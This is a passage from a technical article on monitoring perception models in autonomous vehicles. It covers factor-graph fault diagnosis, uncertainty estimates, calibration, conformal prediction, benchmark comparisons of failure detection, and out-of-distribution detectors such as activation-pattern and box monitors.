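|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 96.7 | 83.0 | 93.3 | 76.7 | 0.8 ms |
| Smallest set of faults | 93.7 | 83.2 | 91.1 | 89.1 | 3.3 ms |
| GraphSAGE network | 96.5 | 82.0 | 92.8 | 76.7 | 0.6 ms |
| GCN network | 96.0 | 81.1 | 92.3 | 71.8 | 0.6 ms |
| GIN network | 96.1 | 79.4 | 91.9 | 83.9 | 0.5 ms |
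| GCNII network | 93.9 | 68.6 | 87.6 | 68.5 | 19.9 ms |
| Rule: less reliable module | 94.6 | 85.6 | 92.4 | 89.1 | 0.1 ms |
| Rule: everything the test checks | 89.1 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 89.1 | 0.1 ms |

The factor graph identified faults best overall, but it beat the fixed ranking by less than one percentage point, and the fixed ranking was better at identifying faulty modules. In these scenarios, knowing which sensor is usually wrong was almost as useful as reasoning over the whole graph. But a fixed ranking would do badly if the radar were the faulty sensor.

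The factor graph's 96.7% accuracy on outputs overstates how well it finds faults, because most failure modes are inactive most of the time. Its reported precision of 85% and recall of 67% match 146 active faults among 1,980 output checks, of which it found 98 and missed 48, along with 17 false reports. Reporting no faults would have been 92.6% accurate, which is better than the rule that reports everything a failed test checks and only about one point worse than the smallest-set search. That search did poorly partly because it assumed Weaker-OR tests and so ignored every test that passed. According to the paper's analysis, the Apollo graph can identify up to five simultaneous faults with OR tests and up to three with Weak-OR tests, but none with certainty with Weaker-OR tests.

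The simple rules detected faults better than the factor graph because they raise an alarm as soon as any test fails, whereas the factor graph may treat a failed test as a false alarm. Each detection figure averages two scores, one for detecting whether any output is faulty and one for detecting whether any module is. On outputs, the factor graph scored 88.5%, one sample away from the simple rules. On modules, it scored only 64.8%, even though a module counted as faulty exactly when its output did. A car could therefore use a simple rule to raise the alarm and the factor graph to find the cause.

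Antonante and colleagues also repeated the evaluation with tests that compared two consecutive moments, for example to check that an obstacle had not vanished. The factor graph's overall identification accuracy rose only from 93.3% to 93.6%, on a slightly different set of samples. The smallest-set search and both simple rules got worse. The main gain was in precision for outputs, which rose from about 90% to 97% for the best method, so false reports became rarer. Every method took less than five milliseconds, except the GCNII network, which took about 25.

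### A deer in the road

In an additional scenario, which none of the methods had trained on, a deer crossed the road ahead of the car. The radar detected it but the camera didn't, so the consistency test between them failed, and the factor graph correctly identified the camera as faulty. The first alarm came 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car was travelling at 8.43 metres per second (about 30 km/h) and could have stopped in 1.4 seconds.

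As the car gets closer, the deer leaves the radar's field of view and enters the lidar's. For a few metres, the camera and lidar detectors both miss it, so no test fails and the alarm stops. The alarm starts again when the deer comes back into the radar's view. If a car took the end of an alarm to mean that the road was clear, it could speed up again in that gap. Antonante and colleagues suggest a test that predicts where the deer should be after it leaves the radar's view, since it is unlikely to have disappeared.

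In ten runs of the scenario in different light and weather, the alarm came an average of 7.54 seconds before the collision, and there were no false alarms. But ten runs of one scenario can't establish a false-alarm rate for ordinary driving. The monitor also didn't control the brakes, so the experiment doesn't show whether a car would have avoided the deer.

### Beyond the simulator tests

Antonante and colleagues left tests on real recordings to future work. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a follow-up from the same university, MIT, estimates how much a detected fault matters. It constructs another plausible version of the scene and compares the risk of the car's planned path in the two versions. If the camera may have missed another vehicle far from the path, the risk hardly changes and the car can drive on. On NuPlan, a benchmark for driving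 planners, this method's F1 score was twice that of the best alternative. Because the method needs a detected fault, it can't help with a shared failure that no monitor has detected.

A robot can also move in a way that makes a fault easier to identify. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) predicts what the perception system should output under each possible fault and uses the robot's control inputs to tell the faults apart. For example, a frozen camera and a working one can produce the same image while a robot stands still in an empty room. If the robot turns, only the working camera's image changes.

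## How do uncertainty estimates signal errors?

Consistency checks need a second output to compare with the first. An uncertainty estimate can come from the base model alone, because a classifier gives a probability for every class, not just the one it picks.

The last layer of a classification network computes a number *z*ₖ for each class *k*. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1:

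*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

If a classifier's scores for pedestrian, cyclist and car are 2, 1 and 0, the softmax function converts them to probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier outputs "pedestrian", the class with the highest probability. The simplest uncertainty-based monitor raises an alarm when the highest probability falls below a threshold.

This score ignores how the rest of the probability is spread. Entropy uses all the classes:

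*H*(*p*) = −Σₖ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ

The entropy of the predicted class probabilities is 0 bits when one class has all the probability, and it is largest when all classes are equally likely. The probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give 1 bit, while 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give 1.5 bits, although the highest probability is the same in both cases.

Both scores depend on small differences near 1, which rounding can erase. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) found that in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a vision transformer's highest probability came out as exactly 1 for 82% of images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The monitor couldn't rank those images. Its AUROC for errors was 0.69 in 16-bit arithmetic, 0.86 in 32-bit and 0.95 in 64-bit. Developers can avoid this problem by calculating the score from the numbers *z*ₖ at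 higher precision.

### Noise, lack of knowledge and calibration

A classifier can be unsure for two reasons. A distant figure may cover so few pixels that nobody could tell from the image whether it is a pedestrian or a post. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, or noise in the data, and more training images won't remove it. The classifier may also have seen too few examples of something, such as a person on an electric unicycle. This is epistemic uncertainty, or lack of knowledge in the model, and more training images can reduce it. A probability of 0.5 alone doesn't show which kind is responsible.

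A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that predictions with a probability of 0.9 are right nine times out of ten. A given classifier may not be calibrated. To measure calibration, developers usually sort predictions into bins by their highest probability and compare each bin's average probability with its accuracy. If 100 predictions in a bin average 0.9 but only 70 are right, the gap is 0.2. The expected calibration error is the average gap across bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each.

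A common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides every *z*ₖ by a constant *T* before the softmax. Developers choose *T* on labelled images held back from training. With *T* = 2, the probabilities in the pedestrian example become 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, so the model still predicts "pedestrian" but with less confidence.

A monitor has to give errors higher alarm scores than successes, and good calibration doesn't guarantee this. A classifier that is right 80% of the time and always reports 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't separate errors from successes (AUROC 0.5). A classifier that reports 0.999 when it is right and 0.95 when it is wrong is overconfident, but a threshold between the two values would catch every error. Ferreira and colleagues warn that developers can't use a network's output scores as they are, because wrong outputs can come with high confidence. Developers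 therefore can't read the scores as error rates, but a threshold chosen on labelled data can still work if errors tend to get lower confidence than successes.

### Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles

Developers usually estimate epistemic uncertainty by comparing several predictions for the same image. Monte Carlo dropout produces these predictions with one network by switching off random neurons both during training and at runtime. Jaeger and colleagues averaged the class probabilities over 50 runs for each image.

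A deep ensemble consists of several networks that developers train separately, each from different random starting weights. At runtime, every network processes the image, and the software averages their probabilities. This takes more computation and storage than dropout because developers have to train and store every network.

For either method, let *p*₁ to *p*ₖ be the probabilities from *K* runs or networks, here called members, and let *p̄* be their average. The entropy of the average splits into two parts:

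*H*(*p̄*) = (1/*K*) Σᵢ *H*(*p*ᵢ) + *I*

The left side is the total entropy. On the right, the average entropy of the members represents noise in the data. The remainder, *I*, is the mutual information. It measures how much the members disagree and represents lack of knowledge. The table shows three cases with three members and two classes, pedestrian and background.

| Members' probabilities of "pedestrian" | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
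|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.50, 0.01 | 1 bit | 0.39 bits | 0.61 bits |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 |

In the top row, all members output a probability near 0.5. In the middle row, two members assign near-certain probabilities to opposite answers. The averaged probability is 0.5 in both rows, so only the disagreement between members distinguishes them. An alarm based on total entropy would respond the same way to both rows. One based on mutual information would not go off for the top row, even though the prediction there is no better than chance.

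The bottom row is the dangerous case because, if the object is really a statue, all three members are wrong and neither total entropy nor mutual information gives much warning. The results of Gottschalk and colleagues suggest that such shared failures are common.

Mutual information may still provide a useful warning in driving. Rahman and colleagues describe a simulator study by Michelmore and colleagues in which mutual information was a promising sign of an approaching crash for networks that steer a car directly from images.

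BatchEnsemble needs less memory than a normal ensemble because its members share most of their weights. Each member has its own two short lists of numbers per layer, one that rescales the layer's inputs and one that rescales its outputs (Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*). For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, a normal ensemble member needs a million weights of its own, but a BatchEnsemble member needs only 2,000 extra numbers. Sharing weights may also lead members to make more of the same errors.

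### Uncertainty about boxes

An object detector also predicts where an object is, so its uncertainty includes the position and size of the box. A network can estimate the noise in a coordinate if developers add an output for the variance, *σ*², beside the predicted position, *μ*. If *y* is the correct position, the training penalty is:

½ log *σ*² + (*y* − *μ*)² / (2*σ*²)

A larger variance reduces the penalty for a position error but increases the first term of the loss. The network therefore keeps the total loss lowest by predicting a large variance only where its errors tend to be large. Rahman and colleagues report that Feng and colleagues added a variance output to a lidar vehicle detector and used Monte Carlo dropout to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

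The total variance of an ensemble is the average of its members' predicted variances plus the variance of their predicted positions. Suppose three members place the left edge of a car's box at pixel columns 400, 404 and 408, each with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. The average variance is 9 and the variance between the positions is about 10.7, so the total is about 19.7, or a standard deviation of about 4.4 pixels. A monitor that used only one member's estimate would miss more than half of the variance.

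Before calculating uncertainty, the software has to work out which boxes from different runs belong to the same object, usually by their overlap. If a pedestrian gets a box in only six of ten runs, the four misses are also a sign of uncertainty. But if every run misses the pedestrian, the software has no box to calculate a score from.

The same problem occurs in medical imaging. *IMPACT-Seg* (2026) describes a segmentation model for CT and MRI scans and tests whether uncertainty reveals badly segmented body structures. The alarm score for a structure is the average uncertainty inside its predicted region. Structures that the model missed completely have no such region, so the paper excludes them from the detection scores and reports them separately as undetectable failures. Similarly, a monitor for a car can have a high AUROC for the boxes that the detector reports and still give no warning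 of pedestrians the detector missed.

### From pixels to one alarm

A segmentation network predicts probabilities at every pixel, including the pixels of a pedestrian it has labelled as road, so its uncertainty may be high there even though it predicted no pedestrian segment. The monitor still has to turn millions of pixel scores into one decision.

An image's uncertainty score is usually the average of its pixels' uncertainties, but averaging can hide high uncertainty on a small object. Suppose a distant child covers 2,000 pixels of a two-million-pixel image. If the uncertainty is 0.9 on the child and 0 elsewhere, the average is 0.0009. Another image with a harmless uncertainty of 0.01 everywhere would score about eleven times as high.

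*Better than Average* (Guarino, Winklmayr et al., 2026) compares this average with other ways of combining pixel scores. One alternative is to slide a small window over the image and use the highest average in any window, which would make the child stand out. Another is to average only the pixels above a threshold, but then more uncertainty can produce a lower score. For example, if the threshold is 0.5 and only one pixel is above it, at 0.9, the score is 0.9. If a second pixel then rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the score falls to 0.75.

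The researchers tested these methods in ten settings, including tissue images, lung scans, crops and street scenes. The plain average ranked worst on average at finding bad segmentations. The best method averaged only the most uncertain pixels, taking as many pixels as the network had labeled as foreground. Only one setting involved driving, with a network trained on video-game images and tested on a mix of game images and real ones. It was one of the exceptions where the plain average did not do badly, so the ranking may not hold for street scenes.

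As with learned monitors, developers should choose the alarm threshold on separate data. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026), a study of brain scans, chose the threshold with the best F1 on 30% of the segmentations and applied it unchanged to the other 70%.

### Learning a better confidence score

The highest class probability is a flawed measure of confidence because it can be high for a wrong class. Suppose a classifier gives a pedestrian the probabilities 0.90 for car, 0.08 for pedestrian and 0.02 for cyclist. The highest class probability is 0.90, but the probability of the correct class is only 0.08. In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019), Corbière and colleagues proposed the probability of the correct class, which they called the true class probability, as a better measure of confidence.

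If the true class probability is above 0.5, no other class can have a higher probability, so the classifier must be right. If it is below 1/*K*, where *K* is the number of classes, some other class must have a higher probability, so the classifier must be wrong. Between 1/*K* and 0.5, which is 0.1 to 0.5 with ten classes, the classifier may be right or wrong.

ConfidNet is an extra network that uses a classifier's activations to estimate the probability the classifier assigns to the true class. Developers train it on labelled images to minimise the average squared difference between its estimate and that probability. The classifier stays fixed, so its predictions don't change.

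The true class probability distinguishes a narrow success at 0.55 from a clear one at 0.99, so ConfidNet can learn from successes as well as errors. Developers could instead train it with only two labels, right and wrong, like the failure classifiers in the first family, but it would lose this detail. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) reports that the extra detail improves failure detection when there are very few errors to learn from.

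Rottmann and colleagues trained small models, called meta-classifiers, to assess segments, and Schubert and colleagues trained them to assess boxes. Rottmann's version predicts a segment's IoU from the uncertainty of its pixels and from its geometry, such as size and shape.

Geometry helps the meta-classifier because uncertainty is usually high along the edges of objects, even when the segmentation is good. Edge pixels make up 36% of a segment of 10 by 10 pixels, but about 4% of one of 100 by 100. A small correct segment can therefore have a higher average uncertainty than a large wrong one, and the meta-classifier can learn to allow for size. Maag and colleagues extended the method to use information from earlier frames.

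Both methods score only the boxes or segments that the base model outputs, so they can reveal a false detection or a badly placed box but not an object that the model missed.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns any of these scores into a set of possible answers with a guaranteed error rate. If developers allow an error rate of 10%, the set contains the correct class at least 90% of the time on average. One common version works like this:

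1. Developers set aside labelled images that the classifier did not train on, called the calibration set.
2. For each image, they calculate an error score, which is 1 minus the probability of the correct class.
3. They sort the scores and choose a limit. With 99 images and an allowed error rate of 10%, it is the 90th smallest score.
4. For a new image, the set contains every class whose probability is at least 1 minus the limit.

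The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the new image comes from the same source as the 99 calibration images, its error score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are sorted. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the correct class. The guarantee holds even if the classifier is uncalibrated or inaccurate, but a poor classifier produces larger sets.

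Suppose the limit is 0.7, so the set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.3. A prediction of 0.55 for pedestrian, 0.40 for cyclist and 0.05 for car gives a set containing pedestrian and cyclist. A monitor could raise an alarm whenever the set doesn't contain exactly one class.

The 90% guarantee applies to all images together, so more than 10% of the outputs without an alarm can be wrong. Suppose the set misses the correct class for 100 of 1,000 images, and 700 of the 1,000 raise no alarm because their set has exactly one class. If all 100 misses are among those 700, about 14% of the outputs without an alarm are wrong.

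The rate can also differ between kinds of image. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) tested this on microscope images of mouse bones, each of which several experts had assigned to one of three classes. They compared four ways of constructing the sets, all with a 10% allowed error rate. The sets contained a randomly chosen expert's answer about 90% of the time, as intended. But only 74% to 79% of the images had a set that covered at least 90% of that image's expert answers, so higher coverage on some images offset lower coverage on others. The sets were also large. Even the method with the smallest sets averaged 1.46 classes per set, so at least 23% of its sets contained more than one class and would have set off an alarm.

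The counting argument fails if future images don't resemble the calibration set. If developers calibrate in daylight and the car drives at night, the correct classes may get lower probabilities, so more than 10% of the new error scores can exceed the limit. Consecutive video frames also weaken the argument because they are nearly identical, so 1,000 frames from one drive contain much less information than 1,000 separate scenes.

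The developer of an object detector must also choose what the guarantee applies to. A guarantee about the class of each reported box doesn't cover a pedestrian the detector missed.

### How well the scores rank errors

Jaeger and colleagues compared 13 scores from research fields that had tested their methods separately. They used six image classification datasets and measured the error rate on the accepted images, averaged over all acceptance rates. This average is lower when a method ranks its errors below its correct predictions, and also when it makes fewer errors. The table shows the results for convolutional networks on familiar data, as errors per 1,000 accepted images.

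| Dataset | Highest probability, one run | Highest probability, dropout | Mutual information, dropout | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (wild animals) | 62.3 | 52.6 | 53.5 | 143 |
| BREEDS (everyday objects) | 8.19 | 7.79 | 8.19 | 8.30 |
| CAMELYON (tissue samples) | 10.1 | 6.93 | 7.40 | 5.04 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 70.2 | 67.0 | 76.9 | 72.7 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 5.62 | 5.23 | 5.71 | 5.32 |
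| SVHN (house numbers) | 4.85 | 4.75 | 4.91 | 4.81 |

ConfidNet did better than the plain highest class probability on three datasets and worse on the other three. With dropout, the highest class probability beat mutual information on all six datasets, probably because mutual information leaves out noise in the data, which also causes errors. Across these tests and others with changed images, no method consistently beat the highest class probability, with or without dropout.

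The original ConfidNet paper reported that ConfidNet outperformed dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Jaeger and colleagues confirmed that ConfidNet had the higher AUROC on both datasets. But dropout made the classifier more accurate, which AUROC doesn't measure, and the system with dropout accepted fewer wrong answers in total.

Those classifiers are small by current standards. Jaeger and colleagues also tested a more accurate vision transformer. Dropout improved its highest-probability score on five datasets but raised the errors on iWildCam from 86 to 113 per 1,000.

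Hofman and colleagues tested more methods in a newer benchmark, using ResNet-50 on ImageNet (1,000 classes of everyday photographs) and the smaller ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They reported accuracy averaged over all rejection rates, and the table expresses this as errors per 1,000 accepted images.

| Method | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 73 | 7 |
| Single network with temperature scaling | 86 | 6 |
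| Monte Carlo dropout | 79 | 10 |
| BatchEnsemble | 88 | 7 |
| Deep ensemble | 65 | 3 |

Only 6 of the 23 uncertainty methods did better than the single network on ImageNet. The deep ensemble had the fewest errors, but only about 11% fewer than the single network, and some of that gain comes from more accurate predictions rather than better ranking of the images. Training an ensemble took about 25 hours, compared with 3 hours for one network. Temperature scaling doesn't change the predicted class, so its poor result on ImageNet presumably comes from ranking the images worse.

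Dropout helped in the older benchmark but did worse than the single network in this one, even on CIFAR-10, which both benchmarks used. The two benchmarks tested different networks, and developers can't assume that a gain on one network will carry over to another.

The results for BatchEnsemble also depend on the data. Blørstad and colleagues found that it matched deep ensembles and clearly beat Monte Carlo dropout, but they tested it on tables of numbers and time series, not images. For California house prices, scaled from 0 to 1, the variance predicted with dropout implied a typical error of about 0.15, when the actual error was about 0.10. The variance predicted with BatchEnsemble implied an error of 0.11. Blørstad and colleagues note that Zamyatin and colleagues found BatchEnsemble weaker than deep ensembles on images, which agrees with the ImageNet results.

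Segmentation of street scenes is closer to what a car needs. In *U-SEG*, Smith and Ferrie (2026) tested uncertainty methods on real street images from Cityscapes and simulated ones from VIPER, using the segmentation network Mask2Former with three different backbones. They used the methods to rank images by how badly the network had segmented them.

The study compared the plain network with three ways of getting several predictions for an image. The first was Monte Carlo dropout. The second, test-time augmentation, runs the network on altered copies of the image, such as a mirrored one, and reverses the change in the output. The third uses predictions from earlier video frames, shifted to account for movement.

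For panoptic segmentation, which separates individual objects such as two neighbouring cars, the plain network was best at finding bad segmentations. One possible reason is that the software has to match objects between predictions before averaging them, and a wrong match adds errors. When the network only had to label each pixel with a class, test-time augmentation was simple and effective. Using several predictions also improved calibration by more than 10% in some settings. But no combination of dataset and backbone showed a reliable improvement over the plain network, and Smith and Ferrie suggest starting with the plain network in a non-critical setting. They did not test deep ensembles, the strongest method in the ImageNet comparison.

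None of these benchmarks tests an object detector. The studies of TRIM and LFA tested confidence baselines on object detectors, but those baselines used only the confidence of reported boxes, so the results don't show how well dropout or an ensemble would reveal a missed pedestrian.

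## Why can a model be confident and wrong, and does detecting unfamiliar inputs help?

An alarm that relies on uncertainty can fail to go off for two reasons. The detector may miss an object, so there is no box whose low score could trigger the alarm. Or the network may give a wrong answer a high probability, which happens easily with inputs unlike its training data.

### Missed objects without a score

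Most detectors produce many candidate boxes and then delete nearly all of them. One step deletes every box whose confidence is below a threshold. Another, called non-maximum suppression, deletes a box that overlaps heavily with a more confident one, because the two usually show the same object.

Suppose two pedestrians stand close together, one partly behind the other. The detector gives them confidences of 0.95 and 0.90, but their boxes have an IoU of 0.6 and the limit is 0.5, so non-maximum suppression deletes the 0.90 box. The output is a single box with a confidence of 0.95, and nothing in it indicates that a pedestrian is missing.

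A monitor could read the candidates before the detector deletes them, but most deleted boxes really are duplicates or background, so raising an alarm for each one would cause constant false alarms. Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub faced a similar problem when they considered lowering their detector's threshold for traffic signs in fog. Sometimes the candidates don't help either, because the network classifies the pedestrian as background with high probability, which makes the missed object a confident error too.

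### High probabilities for wrong answers

The softmax function divides all the probability among the classes the network was trained on. If the classes are pedestrian, cyclist and car, all the probability for a deer goes to those three. The network could still divide it evenly, but ordinary training doesn't make it do so for animals missing from the training data.

The result also depends on how large the class scores are. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the top class a probability of 0.67. If an unusual image produces activations that make every score four times as large, the scores become 8, 4 and 0, and the top class gets 0.98, even if the image looks no more like a pedestrian.

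Cheng and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then gave it 10,000 pictures of clothes. For about 4,000 of them, it gave some digit a probability of at least 0.95. Using temperature scaling with *T* = 3 and rejecting every image whose highest probability was below 0.6 removed a large share of the clothes and had little effect on the digits. But clothes were the only unfamiliar images in the test, and Cheng and colleagues cite this as an example of how not to collect data for a monitor.

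### How far real classifiers fall short

Confident errors also occur on familiar images. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure how much they matter by comparing a real classifier with an ideal one that has the same accuracy but rejects its errors first. If the classifier is right on a share *a* of all images and accepts a share *c*, the ideal accuracy on the accepted images is:

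- 1 if *c* ≤ *a*, because the classifier can fill its quota with correct answers;
- *a*/*c* if *c* > *a*, because some of the accepted answers must then be wrong.

A classifier with 90% accuracy could therefore be right on every image it accepts if it accepts 80% of images, and on 94.7% of those it accepts if it accepts 95%. If its actual accuracy at the 80% acceptance rate is 96%, the gap is 0.04. Averaging the gap over all acceptance rates gives one number for the whole classifier.

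Rabanser and Papernot show that the gap can't be larger than the sum of five terms:

- noise in the data;
- the limits of the network, which may be too small to learn the task;
- ranking errors, where a wrong answer has higher confidence than a right one;
- chance, because developers set and test the threshold on a limited number of images;
- everything else, mainly incomplete training and differences between the training images and the new ones.

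If developers use only 100 images to choose a threshold meant to accept 80% of images, the real acceptance rate typically differs from the target by about four percentage points due to chance.

The sum is an upper limit, so it doesn't show how much of a particular gap each source causes, and the sources overlap. A larger network, for instance, often ranks its answers better too. (The printed definition of the second term also seems to contain a slip. With two classes, it counts a perfect classifier's correct answers for one of the classes as errors. The experiments measure the gap directly, so they don't depend on it.)

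Rabanser's thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), gives the average gap and the expected calibration error on CIFAR-100 for three networks. Self-adaptive training, in the third row, changes doubtful labels during training and adds an option to abstain.

| Method | Small network: gap | Small network: calibration error | ResNet-18: gap | ResNet-18: calibration error | WideResNet-50: gap | WideResNet-50: calibration error |
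|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.086 | 0.142 | 0.033 | 0.052 | 0.031 | 0.066 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.085 | 0.008 | 0.033 | 0.045 | 0.032 | 0.050 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 | 0.116 | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.028 | 0.046 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.065 | 0.019 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.030 |

Temperature scaling removed nearly all of the small network's calibration error but left its gap almost unchanged. A monitor accepts images in order of confidence, so calibration that keeps this order doesn't change which images it accepts. With more than two classes, temperature scaling can change the order. In an example by Rabanser and Papernot, one image has class scores of −2, −3 and −3 and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. Dividing the scores by 3 changes the images' highest probabilities from 0.58 and 0.51 to 0.41 and 0.43, which reverses their order. Rabanser and Papernot consider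 such swaps too rare to matter. That fits their results on CIFAR-100, but perhaps not those of Hofman and colleagues on ImageNet, where temperature scaling led to more accepted errors.

Rabanser and Papernot also tested whether a second network could predict a classifier's errors better than the classifier's own confidence does. They trained it on held-out images, using activations from the classifier's last hidden layer, much like the monitors that learn from past failures. On CIFAR-10, the second network's advantage hardly grew as the classifier trained. On CIFAR-100, it grew considerably when the classifier's highest probability served as its confidence, with or without temperature scaling, but hardly at all with self-adaptive training or an ensemble. On photographs of 196 car models, it grew noticeably with every method except the ensemble. A monitor trained on failures may therefore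 add little to a classifier whose confidence already ranks its errors well.

### When the images change

The researchers then applied a classifier to CIFAR-10C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test images with artificial corruptions at five levels of severity. On average, accuracy on the accepted images was 0.4 percentage points below the ideal for clean images and 10.6 points below it at the highest severity, according to Rabanser.

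Part of this growth comes from the larger number of errors. A classifier that rejects images at random has an average gap of −*a* ln *a*, which increases sixfold, from 0.05 to 0.31, when accuracy falls from 95% to 60%. The measured gap grew by a factor of 26, so the confidence scores probably also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

The corruptions include snow, frost and fog, but each severity level mixes them with 12 other kinds, such as blur and image compression, so the figures don't show the effect of weather alone. The photographs are also only 32 pixels wide, and artificial fog on them is a poor substitute for real fog on a road.

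Rabanser and Papernot also report a wider gap for a natural change. They tested the classifier on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for cancer detection, using images from a hospital that had supplied none of the training data. Other measures of uncertainty may work better when the location changes. In Rabiee and Biswas's simulation, disagreement among the models in an ensemble revealed almost as many depth errors in a new neighbourhood as in the familiar city, with slightly more false alarms.

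### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

If confidence is least reliable on unfamiliar images, a monitor can try to detect those images directly. Such a monitor also scores every frame, whether or not the detector reports a box. It needs a description of what the training data look like, but no examples of failures.

One approach is to measure how far the activations for a new image are from those for the training images. For a single neuron, developers can calculate the mean and standard deviation of its activation over the training images and raise an alarm when a new value is more than three standard deviations from the mean. Checking many neurons separately in this way misses unusual combinations. Suppose two neurons both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. If one has a value of 2 and the other −2, neither raises an alarm,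 even though the combination is very unusual.

The Mahalanobis distance takes such correlations into account:

*D*² = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)

Here *x* is the list of activations, *μ* is their mean over the training images, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the neurons vary together. In the example, the distance is about 2.1 for the pair (2, 2) and about 8.9 for (2, −2).

Density models estimate how common an input is among the training data and raise an alarm when the estimate is low. The simplest one assumes that the network's activations follow a Gaussian distribution, so a larger Mahalanobis distance always means a lower density. But real activations need not follow that distribution. Under a Gaussian, only 0.3% of a neuron's values are more than three standard deviations from the mean. Cheng and colleagues recommend Chebyshev's inequality as a safer basis because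 it holds for any distribution. It allows up to 11% of values to be that far from the mean.

Another common alarm score is reconstruction error, the difference between an image and a network's rebuilt copy of it. The network, called an autoencoder, compresses the image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. Developers train it only on familiar images, so it usually rebuilds those well and others badly.

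Richter and Roy (2017) used an autoencoder on a robot that navigated by camera. One network predicted from the image whether a movement would end in a collision, and the autoencoder checked whether the image resembled the training data. If it didn't, the robot ignored the prediction and switched to more cautious behaviour. A false alarm only slows the robot somewhat, but the check doesn't protect it when the network makes a mistake in a familiar-looking corridor.

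### Stored activation patterns

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2019) introduced activation-pattern monitors. Their monitor records each neuron as 1 if its activation is above zero and 0 otherwise. It then compares the resulting pattern with stored patterns by Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two patterns differ, and raises an alarm if the smallest distance is above a limit.

Here is an invented example with six neurons, three stored patterns and two new images.

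| Stored pattern | Distance to new image A (100110) | Distance to new image B (011001) |
|---|---|---|
| 110100 | 2 | 4 |
| 110110 | 1 | 5 |
| 001011 | 4 | 2 |

Image A differs from the second stored pattern only in the second position, so its smallest distance is 1. Image B's smallest distance is 2. If the monitor tolerates one difference, it accepts A and raises an alarm for B. If it tolerates none, it raises an alarm for both.

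A real monitor may have to store a very large number of patterns. The original method keeps them in a binary decision diagram, a compact graph in which lookup time grows only linearly with the number of neurons. A later version stores them as plain arrays and compares them in parallel on a graphics processor.

The patterns discard the size of each activation, so 0.01 and 50 both become 1. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2020) and another group that included Cheng independently developed box monitors, which keep some of this information. These monitors record the smallest and largest value of each neuron over the training images, add a small margin, and raise an alarm when any neuron's value falls outside its range. A single box still accepts unusual combinations. If two neurons are always either both near 0 or both near 1 in training, an image with values of 0.1 and 0.9 is inside the box.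 A later method sorts the training images into clusters and gives each cluster its own box, which would exclude that image.

### Unfamiliar does not mean wrong

All these methods detect unfamiliar inputs, but a car needs to detect when the model is wrong, whether or not the input is familiar. An object detector may find every car in a kind of fog it never trained on, and it may miss an ordinary pedestrian on an ordinary street. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) therefore argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that researchers should judge a monitor by whether it rejects wrong outputs.

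This invented test with 1,000 frames shows how much the difference can matter.

| | Base model right | Base model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | 855 (ordinary street, every object found) | 45 (ordinary street, pedestrian missed) |
| Unfamiliar input | 70 (new kind of fog, every object found) | 30 (deer classified as a cyclist) |

Suppose a monitor separates familiar from unfamiliar frames perfectly, so its AUROC for that task is 1. It raises an alarm on 100 frames, but only 30 of them contain errors, and it misses 45 other frames that do. Its recall for errors is therefore 40%, with a false-alarm rate of 7.6%, and its AUROC for detecting errors is 0.66.

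Guérin and colleagues tested monitors on widely used datasets and found that very good results at detecting unfamiliar inputs could give a false impression of safety. The monitor that ranked best on that task wasn't necessarily the best at detecting errors. Monitors also improved when their training data excluded images that the base model gets wrong. This makes sense for a monitor that relies on stored patterns, because it would otherwise treat the pattern of a known error as normal. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) likewise points out that classifiers often misclassify some of their own training images, even though researchers count all of those images as familiar.

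Unfamiliarity is also hard to define. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues distinguish several kinds. An object may belong to none of the model's classes. For example, Cityscapes has no class for dogs, so a segmentation network trained on it can't label a dog correctly. The objects may be familiar but the image altered, for example by fog or a faulty sensor. Or a familiar object may appear in an unusual form, such as an overturned truck. The model may still be right in the last two cases, so an unfamiliar input doesn't always lead to an error.

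The dog example is therefore a good reason to keep such detectors. Another reason is that many safety guarantees, including that of conformal prediction, hold only for familiar inputs. Cheng and colleagues designed their box monitor to check this kind of condition. Engineers first prove that the later layers of a network can't produce a certain dangerous output as long as the activations stay inside the box. An alarm then means that the proof no longer applies, which is worth knowing even if the output is right.

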